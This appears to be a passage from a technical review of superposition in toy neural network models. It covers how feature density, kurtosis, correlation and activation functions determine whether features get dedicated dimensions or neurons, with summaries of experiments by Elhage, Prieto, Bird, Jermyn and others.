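In the extreme case, the feature's square is constant, for instance because the feature is always +1 or −1. Its kurtosis is then 1, and it always contributes vᵢ to the target. The bias can supply that constant, so dropping the feature doesn't increase the loss, however large vᵢ is.

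Fixing the variance at 1 hides one way that density does help. Suppose a feature has density p, is +1 or −1 when active, and enters the target with a coefficient u on its squared value. Rescaling the feature to variance 1 changes this coefficient to v = up, which rises in proportion to p if u stays the same.

| Density | Kurtosis | v needed for a whole dimension | u needed for a whole dimension |
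|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | λ | 100λ |
| 0.1 | 10 | λ | 10λ |
| 1/3 | 3 | λ | 3λ |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.41λ | 2.83λ |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 4.24λ | 4.71λ |
| 1 | 1 | never | never |

Whether frequent features are more likely to get their own dimension depends on what stays fixed as frequency changes. If a feature contributes the same amount each time it is active, greater frequency makes a dedicated dimension more likely until the feature is active on half of all inputs. Beyond that point, its contribution becomes more predictable, so the bias can replace more of it. The pentagon experiment by Elhage and colleagues, in which neighbouring features moved away from one that was active more often, also kept the size of the active values fixed.

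The table assumes a fixed λ, which is only an approximation when there are few features. Suppose there are six features in three dimensions, and five of them have v = 1 and kurtosis 10. The exact requirement for the sixth is then V ≥ 1.875 if its kurtosis is 3 or more, and about V ≥ 2.61 if it is always active and spread uniformly around zero (kurtosis 1.8). In such a small system, a feature with kurtosis slightly below 3 can still share dimensions. For example, a sixth feature with kurtosis 2.9 and V = 1.6 gets about a quarter of a dimension, because λ rises as the feature takes more capacity.

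### Comparison with the trained ReLU model

The most relevant experiment with the ReLU model used 20 features in five dimensions. Elhage and colleagues gave feature i an importance of 0.7ⁱ, so each feature mattered 30 percent less than the one before, and trained networks at several levels of sparsity. When features were dense, the network represented the five most important ones in a dimension each and left out the rest, as a linear model would. As sparsity increased, less important features began to share dimensions in antipodal pairs, while the most important ones still had dimensions to themselves. At high sparsity, all the features shared dimensions. A larger version, with 80 features in 20 dimensions and importance 0.9ⁱ, produced essentially the same results. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic findings.

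Whether the quadratic model agrees with this depends on how we translate importance. We can set vᵢ equal to the importance, as the shared name suggests, or set vᵢ² equal to it. Applying the allocation formula to 20 features in five dimensions gives these predictions:

| Kurtosis | If vᵢ = 0.7ⁱ | If vᵢ² = 0.7ⁱ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or less | 5 dedicated, 15 dropped | 5 dedicated, 15 dropped |
| 10 | 3 dedicated, 5 sharing, 12 dropped | 2 dedicated, 8 sharing, 10 dropped |
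| 100 | 2 dedicated, 11 sharing, 7 dropped | 0 dedicated, 20 sharing |

Under the first translation, where vᵢ equals the importance, the top two features keep their own dimensions however sparse the data become, which contradicts the experiment. Under the second, where vᵢ² equals the importance, the last dedicated feature starts to share at a kurtosis of about 30, or a density of about 0.06 for values spread uniformly around zero. The difference is clearer in the larger version, where 11 of the 80 features would stay dedicated at any sparsity under the first translation and only one would, and only just, under the second.

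There is also a reason to prefer vᵢ² that doesn't depend on the result. The loss from dropping a feature is proportional to its importance in the ReLU model and equal to (k − 1)vᵢ² in the quadratic model. If importance is to measure this loss in both models, it has to correspond to vᵢ². The ceiling of 2.5 for six features in three dimensions then becomes 6.25 in units of the ReLU model's importance.

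The two-feature losses from the ReLU model give a rough check on the quadratic model's density threshold of 0.06. If the 20-feature network uses only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs, with no biases, five pairs hold the ten most important features. To give the top feature its own dimension, the network has to drop the tenth, which is about 4 percent as important as the first. This lowers the loss when p(I₁ + I₁₀) > 2I₁₀, which holds at densities above about 0.08, close to the quadratic model's threshold. By the same reasoning, all five dimensions go to single features only above a density of about 0.82. The calculation leaves out the other shapes that trained networks form at high sparsity.

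The agreement doesn't hold in every case. Scherlis and colleagues trained the ReLU model with six features in three dimensions and found that a feature could still share dimensions with others when it was orders of magnitude more important than any of them. In the quadratic model, that feature would have had its own dimension once it was 6.25 times as important as the others. With six features in five dimensions, the ReLU model no longer behaved this way.

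Antipodal pairs can explain both results. In three dimensions, three pairs hold six features, so giving one feature its own dimension leaves two dimensions for the other five. If the network drops one of those five, the two-feature threshold applies unchanged, and it is very high for rare features. Arranging the five as a pentagon could lower the threshold somewhat. In five dimensions, two of the less important features can form the only pair needed, which leaves a dimension for each of the other four.

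Pairs have no such advantage in the quadratic model. It has a single output, so any error is an error in the total, and it has no ReLU to remove false readings for inactive features. In the ReLU model, pairs work well enough that Scherlis and colleagues found a large region of the phase diagram where capacities stay near 1/2. Elhage and colleagues likewise found that a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions used half a dimension per represented feature over a wide range of sparsity. If no capacity is wasted, the capacities in each orthogonal group of directions must add up to a whole number, so small groups limit how finely the network can divide its dimensions.

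This may also explain why the quadratic model and a trained network disagree about the least important features. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained the ReLU model with 32 features in eight dimensions, importance 0.9ⁱ and a density of 0.05. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. At the corresponding kurtosis of 36, the quadratic model drops none of them if vᵢ² is the importance, and five if vᵢ is. Setting vᵢ² equal to importance therefore works well for the top features but badly for the bottom ones, where the quadratic model can assign a feature a few hundredths of a dimension, which is not possible in a network built from small groups.

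When all features are equally important and the kurtosis is above 3, the quadratic model predicts an even split, with each feature getting D/N of a dimension. Bal put 40, 80 and 160 equally important features into 20 dimensions and found no dedicated features at sparsities of 80 percent or more. In the same measurements, all the features count as dedicated when the data are dense, which is impossible with 20 dimensions. This happens because the formula has |Wᵢ|² in the numerator where capacity has |Wᵢ|⁴, so a feature with almost no weight can score 1.

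The correction also changes how to interpret Bal's most extreme case, which has 160 features at 99 percent sparsity. Bal reports a score of about 0.08 per feature and suggests a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". Multiplying that score by the average squared length of 1.40 gives a capacity of about 0.11, close to the even share of 20/160 = 0.125.

### Correlated features and incomplete training

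The quadratic solution depends on the features being independent. For two independent features, the product x₁x₂ does not help predict the target and only adds error. If the features are correlated, the product can help predict the target, and the loss no longer splits into one term per feature.

Correlations between features can also change their arrangement in the ReLU model. Prieto and colleagues trained it on 12 features whose correlations formed a circle, with each feature most strongly correlated with its neighbours. With fewer than six dimensions, the network also placed the features in a circle and used their overlaps to help reconstruct them. With six to ten dimensions, it switched to antipodal pairs, and with 12 it gave every feature its own dimension. The number of dimensions therefore influenced whether the network used overlap or relied on the ReLU to remove it. An estimate of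 the value of capacity that assumes overlap is always harmful would be wrong when there are fewer than six dimensions.

The allocation formula also describes an optimum, and as Shi and colleagues point out, a phase diagram made from trained networks depends on whether training reaches it. In Bal's experiments with 20 features in 20 dimensions, every feature can have its own dimension, so there is no reason to share. But training had not reached this optimum after 1,500 steps, when about 8 percent of the features appeared to share at 95 percent sparsity and about 82 percent at 99 percent sparsity. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their weights take longer to settle, and stopping too early can make slow learning look like superposition.

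## Interference that sparsity does not remove

Sparsity makes sharing cheap because two rare, independent features are seldom active on the same input. In the two-feature condition p₁(I₁ + I₂) > 2I₂, the density p₁ stands for the probability that feature 1 is active when feature 2 is. For independent features this is simply the density of feature 1. For dependent features the condition becomes

P(1 active | 2 active) × (I₁ + I₂) > 2I₂

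This probability can be close to 1 even when feature 2 is very rare, because the two features may nearly always occur together or feature 1 may be active on every input. At a probability of 1, feature 1 keeps the dimension if it is more important than feature 2, however rare feature 2 is.

Suppose two equally important features each have density 0.01. If they are independent, storing them as an antipodal pair gives a loss of 0.000033, a hundredth of the loss from dropping one. If they are always active together, with independent values, the antipodal pair's loss rises to 0.0033, the same as dropping one. In that case, making the features rarer lowers both losses in the same proportion, so sharing gains no advantage.

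### A signal on every input

Take a signal s that varies on every input, with mean 0 and variance 1, and a feature x that equals 1 on one input in 1,000 and 0 otherwise. The two are independent, and their directions have length 1 and an overlap of 0.1. Reading the feature with a dot product gives x + 0.1s.

The interference has variance 0.1² × 1 = 0.01, ten times the feature's own variance of about 0.001. The best linear rescaling of the reading therefore explains only about 9 percent of the feature's variance. If the feature becomes rarer, its variance falls further while the interference stays the same.

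The overlap adds little interference to the signal. The signal's reading picks up 0.1x, which has a variance of about 0.00001, so 1,000 such features would add interference equal to 1 percent of the signal's variance. Giving the signal a dedicated dimension would therefore mainly reduce interference in the other features' readings.

Interference is a smaller problem for a network with a nonlinearity than comparing variances suggests. An active feature adds 1 to the reading, while the interference has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 separates the two almost perfectly. If the interference is Gaussian, the threshold gives a false detection about once in 3.5 million inputs.

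A larger signal makes filtering harder. The table shows what happens per million inputs, of which 1,000 contain the feature.

| Standard deviation of the signal | False detections at a threshold of 0.5 | Threshold with the fewest errors | Activations missed at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.57 | almost none |
| 1.6 | 890 | 0.68 | 2% |
| 2 | 6,200 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 3 | 48,000 | 1.12 | 66% |
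| 5 | 158,000 | 2.23 | 99% |
| 10 | 308,000 | 7.41 | all |

At a standard deviation of 10, the interference is typically as large as the feature itself, and thresholding is useless. But thresholding becomes unreliable at much smaller standard deviations. At 1.6, a threshold of 0.5 gives nearly as many false detections as real ones. As the standard deviation grows, raising the threshold helps at first, but at 3 the threshold with the fewest errors misses two thirds of the activations.

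The exact limit depends on the signal's extreme values. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) states that a threshold is certain to work only if the highest reading of an inactive feature is below the lowest reading of an active one. For a feature of size 1, interference of either sign must stay below 0.5 in magnitude. A Gaussian signal has no maximum, so it never meets this condition. A signal that is always +σ or −σ interferes by exactly 0.1σ, so the threshold works perfectly until σ reaches 5.

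Filtering also works best for on/off features. If a feature's active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a threshold of 0.5 removes half of them along with the interference.

An overlap of 0.1 is typical of random directions in 100 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions the typical overlap is 1/64, so the signal would have to be 6.4 times as large to interfere as much. However, it would overlap by about 1/64 with nearly every feature in the layer. Trained language models do contain densely active directions, so the question matters in practice.

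### The constant part and the varying part

Suppose the signal has mean 100 instead of 0 and still has variance 1. It now adds 10 to the feature's reading on average, ten times what the feature adds when active. A bias of −10 cancels this average, and the remaining interference again has variance 0.01.

Prieto and colleagues give a general formula for the best bias in the toy model without its ReLU: (I − WᵀW)E[x], where I is the identity matrix and E[x] lists the features' averages. With this bias, the network in effect works only with each feature's deviation from its average, so a feature that never changes causes no interference.

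Density therefore does not predict interference well for signals that are always active. A constant signal and one that varies widely both have density 1, but only the varying one interferes.

A negative overlap doesn't solve the problem either. If the signal is always positive and its overlap with the feature is −0.1, a ReLU keeps the reading at zero when the feature is inactive. But when the feature is active, the reading is too low by 0.1 times the signal's value. A bias can correct the average error but not the variation around it.

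### Features that occur together

Elhage and colleagues studied joint activation by training the toy model on bundles of linked features. For each bundle, they randomly chose whether all the features were zero or all were active, then gave each active feature its own random value. An image classifier might have one such bundle for animals (fur, ears, eyes) and another for buildings (corners, windows, doors).

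When the networks had to represent two bundles of two features in two dimensions, they placed the features of each bundle at right angles. When only one feature of a set could be active at a time, they placed the features of that set in opposite directions.

A larger network with ten dimensions represented two bundles of ten features each. Within each bundle, the ten directions were almost perpendicular, so nearly all the overlap was between features from different bundles. If the directions within each bundle are exactly perpendicular, every feature has capacity 1/2, because a direction of length 1 has a total squared overlap of 1 with any complete set of perpendicular directions. But when only one bundle is active, its features do not interfere with each other.

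These features are orthogonal to the ones they occur with and share space with the ones they don't. A signal that varies on every input occurs with every feature, so it should be orthogonal to all of them, which would give it a dedicated dimension. Elhage and colleagues did not test such a signal. If it took one of the ten dimensions in their network, each bundle would have nine left for its ten features, which could no longer all be orthogonal.

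When there are too few dimensions for orthogonal directions, linked features move closer together. With three linked pairs in two dimensions, the networks arranged the six features in a hexagon and put the two features of each pair side by side. The same networks would not store six independent features in a hexagon. Neighbours in a regular hexagon have an overlap of 0.5, so each feature of a pair raises the other's reading when both are active.

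With denser features, the pairs began to merge. Only the first principal component of each merged pair remained. This is the direction along which the pair's two values vary most, which here is their sum.

| Density | Pairs merged |
|---|---|
| Up to about 0.05 | none |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three |

Above a density of about 0.5, the solution was equivalent to principal component analysis, a linear method that keeps only the directions of greatest variation.

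In the two-feature calculation, with one dimension for one linked pair, merging the features gives a lower loss at every density than dropping one or using an antipodal pair. If both features have importance 1 and independent uniform values, storing only their sum without biases has an expected loss of p/12, compared with p/3 for either alternative. The sum retains seven eighths of the features' combined average square, and the network loses only their difference. In the experiment with three pairs, two dimensions were enough to keep the pairs separate when inputs with several active pairs were rare.

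### Full activation that looks like none

Features that are all active together can also cancel completely, as in the example from Shi and colleagues with three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three vectors add up to (0, 0), so activating all three features equally gives the same hidden vector as an empty input. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features never changes the hidden vector, so the values (0.9, 0.7, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.1, 0) can't be told apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this by using the three directions for red, green and blue, which gives a dark red and a medium salmon the same vector. If at most two of the three primary colours can be present, every vector corresponds to exactly one colour, but white is no longer available.

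A unique vector doesn't guarantee an accurate reading. If the first two features have the value 1 and the third is inactive, the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. A ReLU correctly sets the third to 0, but both active features are read at half their true value.

Elhage and colleagues describe the triangle as three perpendicular directions with the direction (1, 1, 1) projected out. For sparse, independent features, this is the best direction to give up because all three are so rarely active together. If each feature has a density of 0.05, all three are active on one input in 8,000. If the features are linked so that they are always active together, this rises to one input in 20. If one feature is always active and the other two are independent, all three are active on one input in 400.

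### Width and the number of active features

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, ask how wide a layer must be if up to k of its n features can be active at once. They require a single fixed linear map to read every feature to within ε, for every combination of active features with values between −1 and 1.

If k of n features are active, a linear decoder provably needs a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k), and a width of order k² log n is enough. The required width therefore grows nearly with the square of the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number. Decoders that search for the sparsest set of features consistent with the hidden vector need a width of only order k log(n/k).

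The factor of k² comes from the worst case, in which all the interference has the same sign. With k active features, each overlap must be below about ε/k to keep the total below ε. Random directions in m dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√m, so making the overlaps k times smaller takes k² times as many dimensions. The lower bound is harder to prove because the readout may use different directions from those that store the features. Garg and colleagues show that if the layer is too narrow, at least one readout must overlap by more than ε/k with 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, and activating those features together pushes the error above ε.

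Adding a threshold doesn't remove this requirement. For on/off features, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound when the task is only to detect whether each feature is active. The bound also holds if the readout has a bias and a ReLU or any other increasing activation function.

Garg and colleagues don't discuss signals that are always active, but such signals count toward k on every input. Suppose a layer must handle 20 active features, and we add ten always-active signals whose values change from input to input. Treating the signals like other features raises k from 20 to 30 and the k² term by a factor of 2.25. Giving each signal its own dimension adds only ten dimensions and leaves k at 20 for the rest. This comparison uses the width known to be sufficient. The lower bound assumes that any k features can be active together, so it does not prove that a layer with a fixed set of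 always-active signals needs the quadratic increase in width.

A linear readout can ignore a signal even when the signal's direction overlaps with the feature's. In the earlier example, subtracting 0.1 times the signal's direction from the feature's direction gives a readout that ignores the signal and keeps 99 percent of the feature's size. If every other feature's readout does this, those readouts all lie in a space with one dimension fewer. The signal then has a dimension that no other feature's readout uses, even though its capacity, which depends on the stored directions, is below 1. The toy model can't do this because it reads each feature along the same direction that stores it.

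For typical inputs, the required width grows more slowly. Vompa assumes random feature directions and requires only that a given set of active features be readable with high probability. Interference terms with random signs partly cancel, so their sum grows like √k instead of k, and a width proportional to k log n is enough. Ivanitskiy and colleagues find a similar gap between typical and worst-case inputs for on/off features read through a ReLU with a bias. With suitable directions in m dimensions, the readout identifies the active features correctly with high probability when about m/log n of them are active at random. If it has to work for every combination of active features, only about √m can be active at once.

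Even with linear growth, a dedicated dimension takes up little width. For 100,000 features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1 percent, Vompa's formula without extra noise gives a sufficient width of about 134 dimensions per active feature. One more signal of size at most 1 would add another 134 if it shared dimensions in the same way, but only one if it had its own. Larger signals need more width when they share, because interference variance grows with the square of the signal's size. A signal with standard deviation 10 adds as much interference variance as 100 active features of size 1.

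### When correlated features help each other

Interference is harmful only if it makes the reading of a feature less accurate. In the extreme case, two features always have the same value x, and a network can store both in one dimension with W = [0.71, 0.71]. Each feature's reading then gets 0.5x from the feature itself and 0.5x from the other, which add up to the correct value, x. The network therefore has no reason to separate the features, even though both are active whenever either is.

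Prieto and colleagues show that this works for any number of features, provided their values vary in no more independent ways than the layer has dimensions. The interference in a feature's reading is then (1 − |Wᵢ|²)xᵢ, which is exactly the part of the value that the feature's own shorter direction leaves out. The linear solution also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths of its directions add up to only one per dimension, while filtering interference with a ReLU requires about one per represented feature. Weight decay therefore favours overlap between correlated features.

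Real data fit this description only approximately. In the word-list experiments by Prieto and colleagues on 10,000 frequent words, networks with 800 or 1,000 dimensions used helpful interference and filtered out harmful interference, sometimes for the same word. When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network recovered almost none of it. In real word lists, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the other words improved the reconstruction in 81 percent of the lists that contained "Beatles". When similar words occurred without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false reading.

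Frequency also affected the arrangement. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words to the chosen standard, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. Prieto and colleagues classify the frequent words as overlapping, but they count any nonzero overlap, so some of these words could still be close to having their own dimension. In another comparison, the months of the year overlapped in narrow networks but were nearly orthogonal in wider ones, while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped.

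These results seem to conflict with the orthogonal bundles of Elhage and colleagues because the features are correlated in different ways. In the bundles, features are active together, but one feature's value doesn't help predict the exact values of the others. A network can therefore store the sum of two features efficiently, but it loses their difference. As Prieto and colleagues note, all the principal components in the bundle experiment carry a significant share of the variation. In the word lists, far fewer components carry most of it, so other words can provide more of the information a network needs to reconstruct a given word.

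Whether features separate therefore depends on how well they predict one another, as well as on how often they are active together. A signal that varies on every input independently of the other features can't help to reconstruct them, so its overlap with them only adds error. This error can still be large when the signal is partly correlated with them. If the signal in the earlier example had a correlation of 0.5 with the rare feature, three quarters of the interference variance, or 0.0075, would still be unrelated to the feature. That is more than seven times the feature's own variance.

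## How an activation function ties features to neurons

A signal that varies on every input may be worth a dimension of its own. In the basic toy model, that dimension can point in any direction, because rotating the hidden layer changes nothing. The model can predict dedicated neurons only if something makes the neurons' axes different from other directions.

### Why a ReLU breaks the symmetry

An activation function that acts on each neuron separately ties features to neurons. Suppose a hidden layer with a ReLU has two neurons and represents two features whose values lie between 0 and 1. If each feature lies along its own neuron, neither neuron ever receives a negative number, so the ReLU changes nothing and both features can be read exactly.

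Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). When only the second feature is active, with value 1, the neurons receive −0.71 and 0.71, and the ReLU turns the −0.71 into 0. The dot products with the two directions are then 0.5 and 0.5, although the correct values are 0 and 1. The rotated network makes errors like this whenever the second feature has a higher value than the first.

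Swapping two neurons along with their weights still gives an equivalent network. Doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it does too, if the input and output weights are separate. But neither change mixes features that lie on separate neurons.

Elhage and colleagues mention L1 regularization of the hidden layer as another way to make the axes special. This adds the absolute values of the layer's activations to the loss. A feature with value 1 and a direction of length 1 adds 1 to the penalty if its direction lies along one neuron's axis, but about 1.41 if it is spread equally over two neurons.

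### Ten features and five neurons

To test the effect of an activation function, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer of the toy model:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

*Toy Models of Superposition* shows networks with ten features and five neurons, where feature i has an importance of 0.75ⁱ. Networks this small are hard to optimize, so for each density the paper shows the one with the lowest loss out of 1,000 trained.

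| Density | Dedicated neurons | Shared neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above | 5 | none | 5 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2, for three features | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3, for five features | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4, for six features | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | none | 5, for eight features | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | none | 5, with each feature on a pair of neurons | 10 |

At densities from 0.2 to 0.5, the three most important features each keep their own neuron, and the next three share the other two neurons in a kind of binary code. These three features point in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The ReLU turns these into three different patterns, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ReLU also creates some interference, because (1, −1) is orthogonal to (1, 1) but (1, 0) is not.

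The codes for rarer features also align with the neuron axes. At a density of 0.12, one shared neuron separates more important features from less important ones. Each of the more important features uses two of the other three shared neurons, and each of the less important ones uses one. At 0.04 and below, every feature uses a pair of neurons, and five neurons form ten pairs. A feature can therefore align with a small set of neurons without having any neuron to itself.

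### When the network can avoid the ReLU

Elhage and colleagues raise the serious objection that this model gains nothing from the hidden ReLU. The task is only to reproduce the input, and the ReLU restricts how the network can store it. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where the ReLU has no effect.

In the rotated example, a bias of 0.71 is enough to keep the first neuron from going negative. Output biases of −0.5 and 0.5 then correct the readings, making the rotated network exact again. The experiment left out hidden biases for this reason, but a network with enough features can approximate a bias by averaging over many of them.

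An activation function therefore makes the axes special only if the network has to use the part of the function that isn't linear.

### A task that needs the ReLU

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. Active features now take values between −1 and 1, and the input and output weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x)

y′ = ReLU(W₂h + b)

A pair of ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value exactly, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The trained network used this solution when it had three features and six neurons.

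The task also favors aligning neurons with features. The graph of |x₁| bends where x₁ = 0. The output of a neuron that receives x₁ + x₂ bends where the two values cancel, and the output of one that receives x₁ − x₂ bends where they are equal. No weighted sum of such neurons can equal |x₁| everywhere, because none of them bends along the line x₁ = 0. An exact solution needs neurons that receive x₁ alone.

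The main experiment had 100 features and 40 neurons, and feature i had importance 0.8ⁱ. Computing a feature's absolute value exactly takes two neurons, so the network could do this for only 20 features.

| Density | Neurons in the trained network |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0.3 | all dedicated |
| 0.1 | a few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | a few highly polysemantic, for features of low importance |
| 0.01 | more of them highly polysemantic, many still dedicated |
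| 0.003 | shared neurons even more polysemantic |
| 0.001 | all highly polysemantic |

At a density of 0.01, dedicated neurons tend to hold the most important features, while some of the others are highly polysemantic. The capacity argument predicts this split, which here appears in individual neurons. Elhage and colleagues judged by eye how polysemantic the neurons were and chose the network's size to illustrate the effect, so the experiment shows that both kinds of neuron can coexist but not how common each should be.

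Dedicated neurons remain at much lower densities here than in the five-neuron model, which has none at 0.08. The wider range of importance may be part of the reason. The first feature that must share a neuron or go unrepresented is only about 1 percent as important as the top feature here, compared with 24 percent in the five-neuron model.

Many neurons in these networks also have one large weight for a primary feature and several small weights for secondary features. Nearly all of their strongest activations come from the primary feature, while weaker activations can come from any of these features. Looking only at a neuron's strongest activations can therefore make it seem dedicated when it isn't. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found neurons of this kind in language models.

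### Asymmetric superposition

Shared neurons don't have to treat their features equally. In one absolute-value network, Elhage and colleagues found two pairs of neurons that used what they call asymmetric superposition. One neuron in each pair carries two features with weights such as 2 and −1/2, and has output weights of 1/2 and 2:

h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂/2)

The first output receives h/2 and the second receives 2h. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, then h = 2. The first output is correctly 1, but the second is 4 instead of 0. If x₁ = 0 and x₂ = −1, then h = 0.5. The second output is correctly 1, but the first is 0.25 instead of 0.

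With equal weights of 1 and −1, both of these false readings would be 1. The unequal weights reduce the squared error in the first output from 1 to 1/16 but raise it in the second from 1 to 16. Without a correction, that increase would be far too large.

The other neuron in the pair corrects this by inhibiting the second output whenever the first feature would disturb it. For example, it could compute g = ReLU(x₁) and have an output weight of −4 on the second feature. Another neuron, ReLU(x₂), handles positive values of the second feature.

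| x₁ | x₂ | Correct outputs | First output | Second output without g | Second output with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1, 1 | 1.25 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 0 |

With the inhibiting neuron, the second output is wrong only when both features are active. In the last row, h and g together contribute 3 − 4 = −1 to the second output, which cancels the correct value of 1. Elhage and colleagues describe this as turning positive interference into less harmful negative interference.

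In this small example, sharing saves one neuron, but the inhibiting neuron brings the total back to four, which is enough to compute both absolute values exactly without sharing. The arrangement saves neurons only if the inhibiting neuron has another use.

### Moving the axes away from the neurons

If the activation function determines which axes are special, changing its axes should change where representations align. Bird (2025) tested this in *The Spotlight Resonance Method* with small image autoencoders, which are networks that compress and then reconstruct their input. These networks used a version of tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, that acted along chosen directions instead of along the neurons. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

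Bird rotated a cone through the planes spanned by pairs of these directions and counted how many of the layer's activation vectors fell inside it. After training, the vectors clustered around the function's directions or their opposites, and aligned with the neurons only when the function did. The measured layer had no activation function directly before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights. Bird also left out normalization and used a simple optimizer, because normalization or a more complex optimizer could make some axes special on its own.

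The clustering was uneven, with up to about 90 percent of the dataset inside the cone in some planes and almost none in many others. The method also counts whole inputs, not features. Bird points out that alignment across a dataset suggests, but doesn't prove, that single neurons represent single concepts.

In a follow-up, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared networks with special axes to networks without any. The comparison used ordinary tanh and an isotropic version, which treats all directions alike:

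f(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|

The two functions give the same output for vectors along the axes. Elsewhere, ordinary tanh usually changes a vector's direction, while the isotropic version changes only its length. For example, ordinary tanh turns (2, 1) into (0.96, 0.76), which moves it from 27 to 38 degrees above the first axis.

Representations tended to form discrete clusters around the axes with ordinary tanh, but stayed closer to continuous with the isotropic version. Bird extended the comparison to variants of leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Preliminary results also linked the clustering to higher reconstruction error, so alignment with the axes may have a drawback.

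The rotation argument also applies to a layer with an isotropic activation function, so its individual neurons have no special status. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies* (2026) calls such neurons "deindividuated" in its title.

Bird suggests that superposition, too, could result from functions that treat directions differently. The basic toy model only partly supports this. Its features overlap in a hidden layer without special axes, but its output ReLU acts on each feature separately.

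The evidence on alignment is clearer. In these small networks, the activation function determines which axes are special. In experiments by Elhage and colleagues, a feature's importance and density largely determined whether it got its own axis.

### Sharing by accident

Random initialization can also leave several features on one neuron even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2024) calls this incidental polysemanticity and analyzes how it arises during training.

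Their simplest model has a ReLU only on its output, has no biases, and sees one feature at a time. An L1 penalty of strength λ makes the neurons' axes special. Up to constant factors, a positive weight w in the direction W of some feature changes at the rate

(1 − |W|²)w − λ

Weights above λ/(1 − |W|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.01, this threshold is 0.1 when the squared length |W|² is 0.9, and 0.5 when it is 0.98. As the length approaches 1, fewer weights stay above the threshold, until only the largest is left. Each feature therefore tends to end up on the neuron it was most strongly connected to at the start.

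With m neurons, two features have the same favourite neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, the features interfere and only the one with the larger weight stays. If the signs are opposite, both features stay as an antipodal pair, which causes no error because the features never occur together. With n features, the expected number of such pairs is about n²/(4m). For 256 features, this gives 64 pairs with 256 neurons, and still 4 pairs with 4,096 neurons. Experiments over this range agreed with the formula.

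The result depends on showing one feature at a time. If features sometimes occurred together, antipodal pairs would produce errors, and fewer of them might form. But a pair that has already formed would be hard to break up, because moving one of its features slightly towards an unused neuron raises the L1 penalty in proportion to the move but reduces interference only in proportion to the square of the move.

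Lecomte and colleagues present this as an addition to the usual explanation, so a shortage of neurons can still cause sharing as well.

In language models, some neurons may also look more polysemantic than they are. A neuron that responds to both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank" might seem to combine two concepts when it is responding to the word itself. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) separated the two explanations in models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. The neurons that responded overlapped more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning.

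### How training changes the number of dedicated neurons

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) found that training choices can matter a great deal even when the task and the loss stay the same. They compressed 512 features into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix and trained networks to recover the features through a layer of ReLU neurons. Each feature was active with probability 1/64, so an average input had eight active features. To identify dedicated neurons, they presented each feature on its own and counted a neuron as dedicated if one feature accounted for more than 99.9 percent of its total response across these tests.

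Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates (the size of the training steps), but higher rates produced many more dedicated neurons. At the highest rate, 503 features had one dedicated neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that were almost dedicated. All features had the same density and importance in every run, so neither can explain the difference.

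The dedicated neurons had negative biases, which filter out weak interference. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1 and let them decay slowly towards zero. This produced many dedicated neurons at every learning rate they tried. L1 regularization could produce about as many.

Networks pushed towards dedicated neurons had slightly higher loss with 256 to 512 neurons, but lower loss with more than 512. This fits the capacity argument, in which dedicated neurons raise the loss only when there are too few neurons for each feature to have its own.

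Dedicated neurons became rarer as features became denser, the opposite of what Elhage and colleagues found in their experiments, and almost none were left when the average input contained about 128 active features. This is probably because the bottleneck is in a different place. These networks receive features already compressed into 64 numbers, and the neurons have to separate them, which becomes impossible when too many are active at once. Whether density favours dedicated neurons therefore depends on whether the number of neurons is the bottleneck.

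Jermyn and colleagues found similar results with GeLU once they adjusted the starting biases. They also tried the softmax linear unit, an activation function in which strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones, but the networks behaved so differently that the researchers stopped without clear results.

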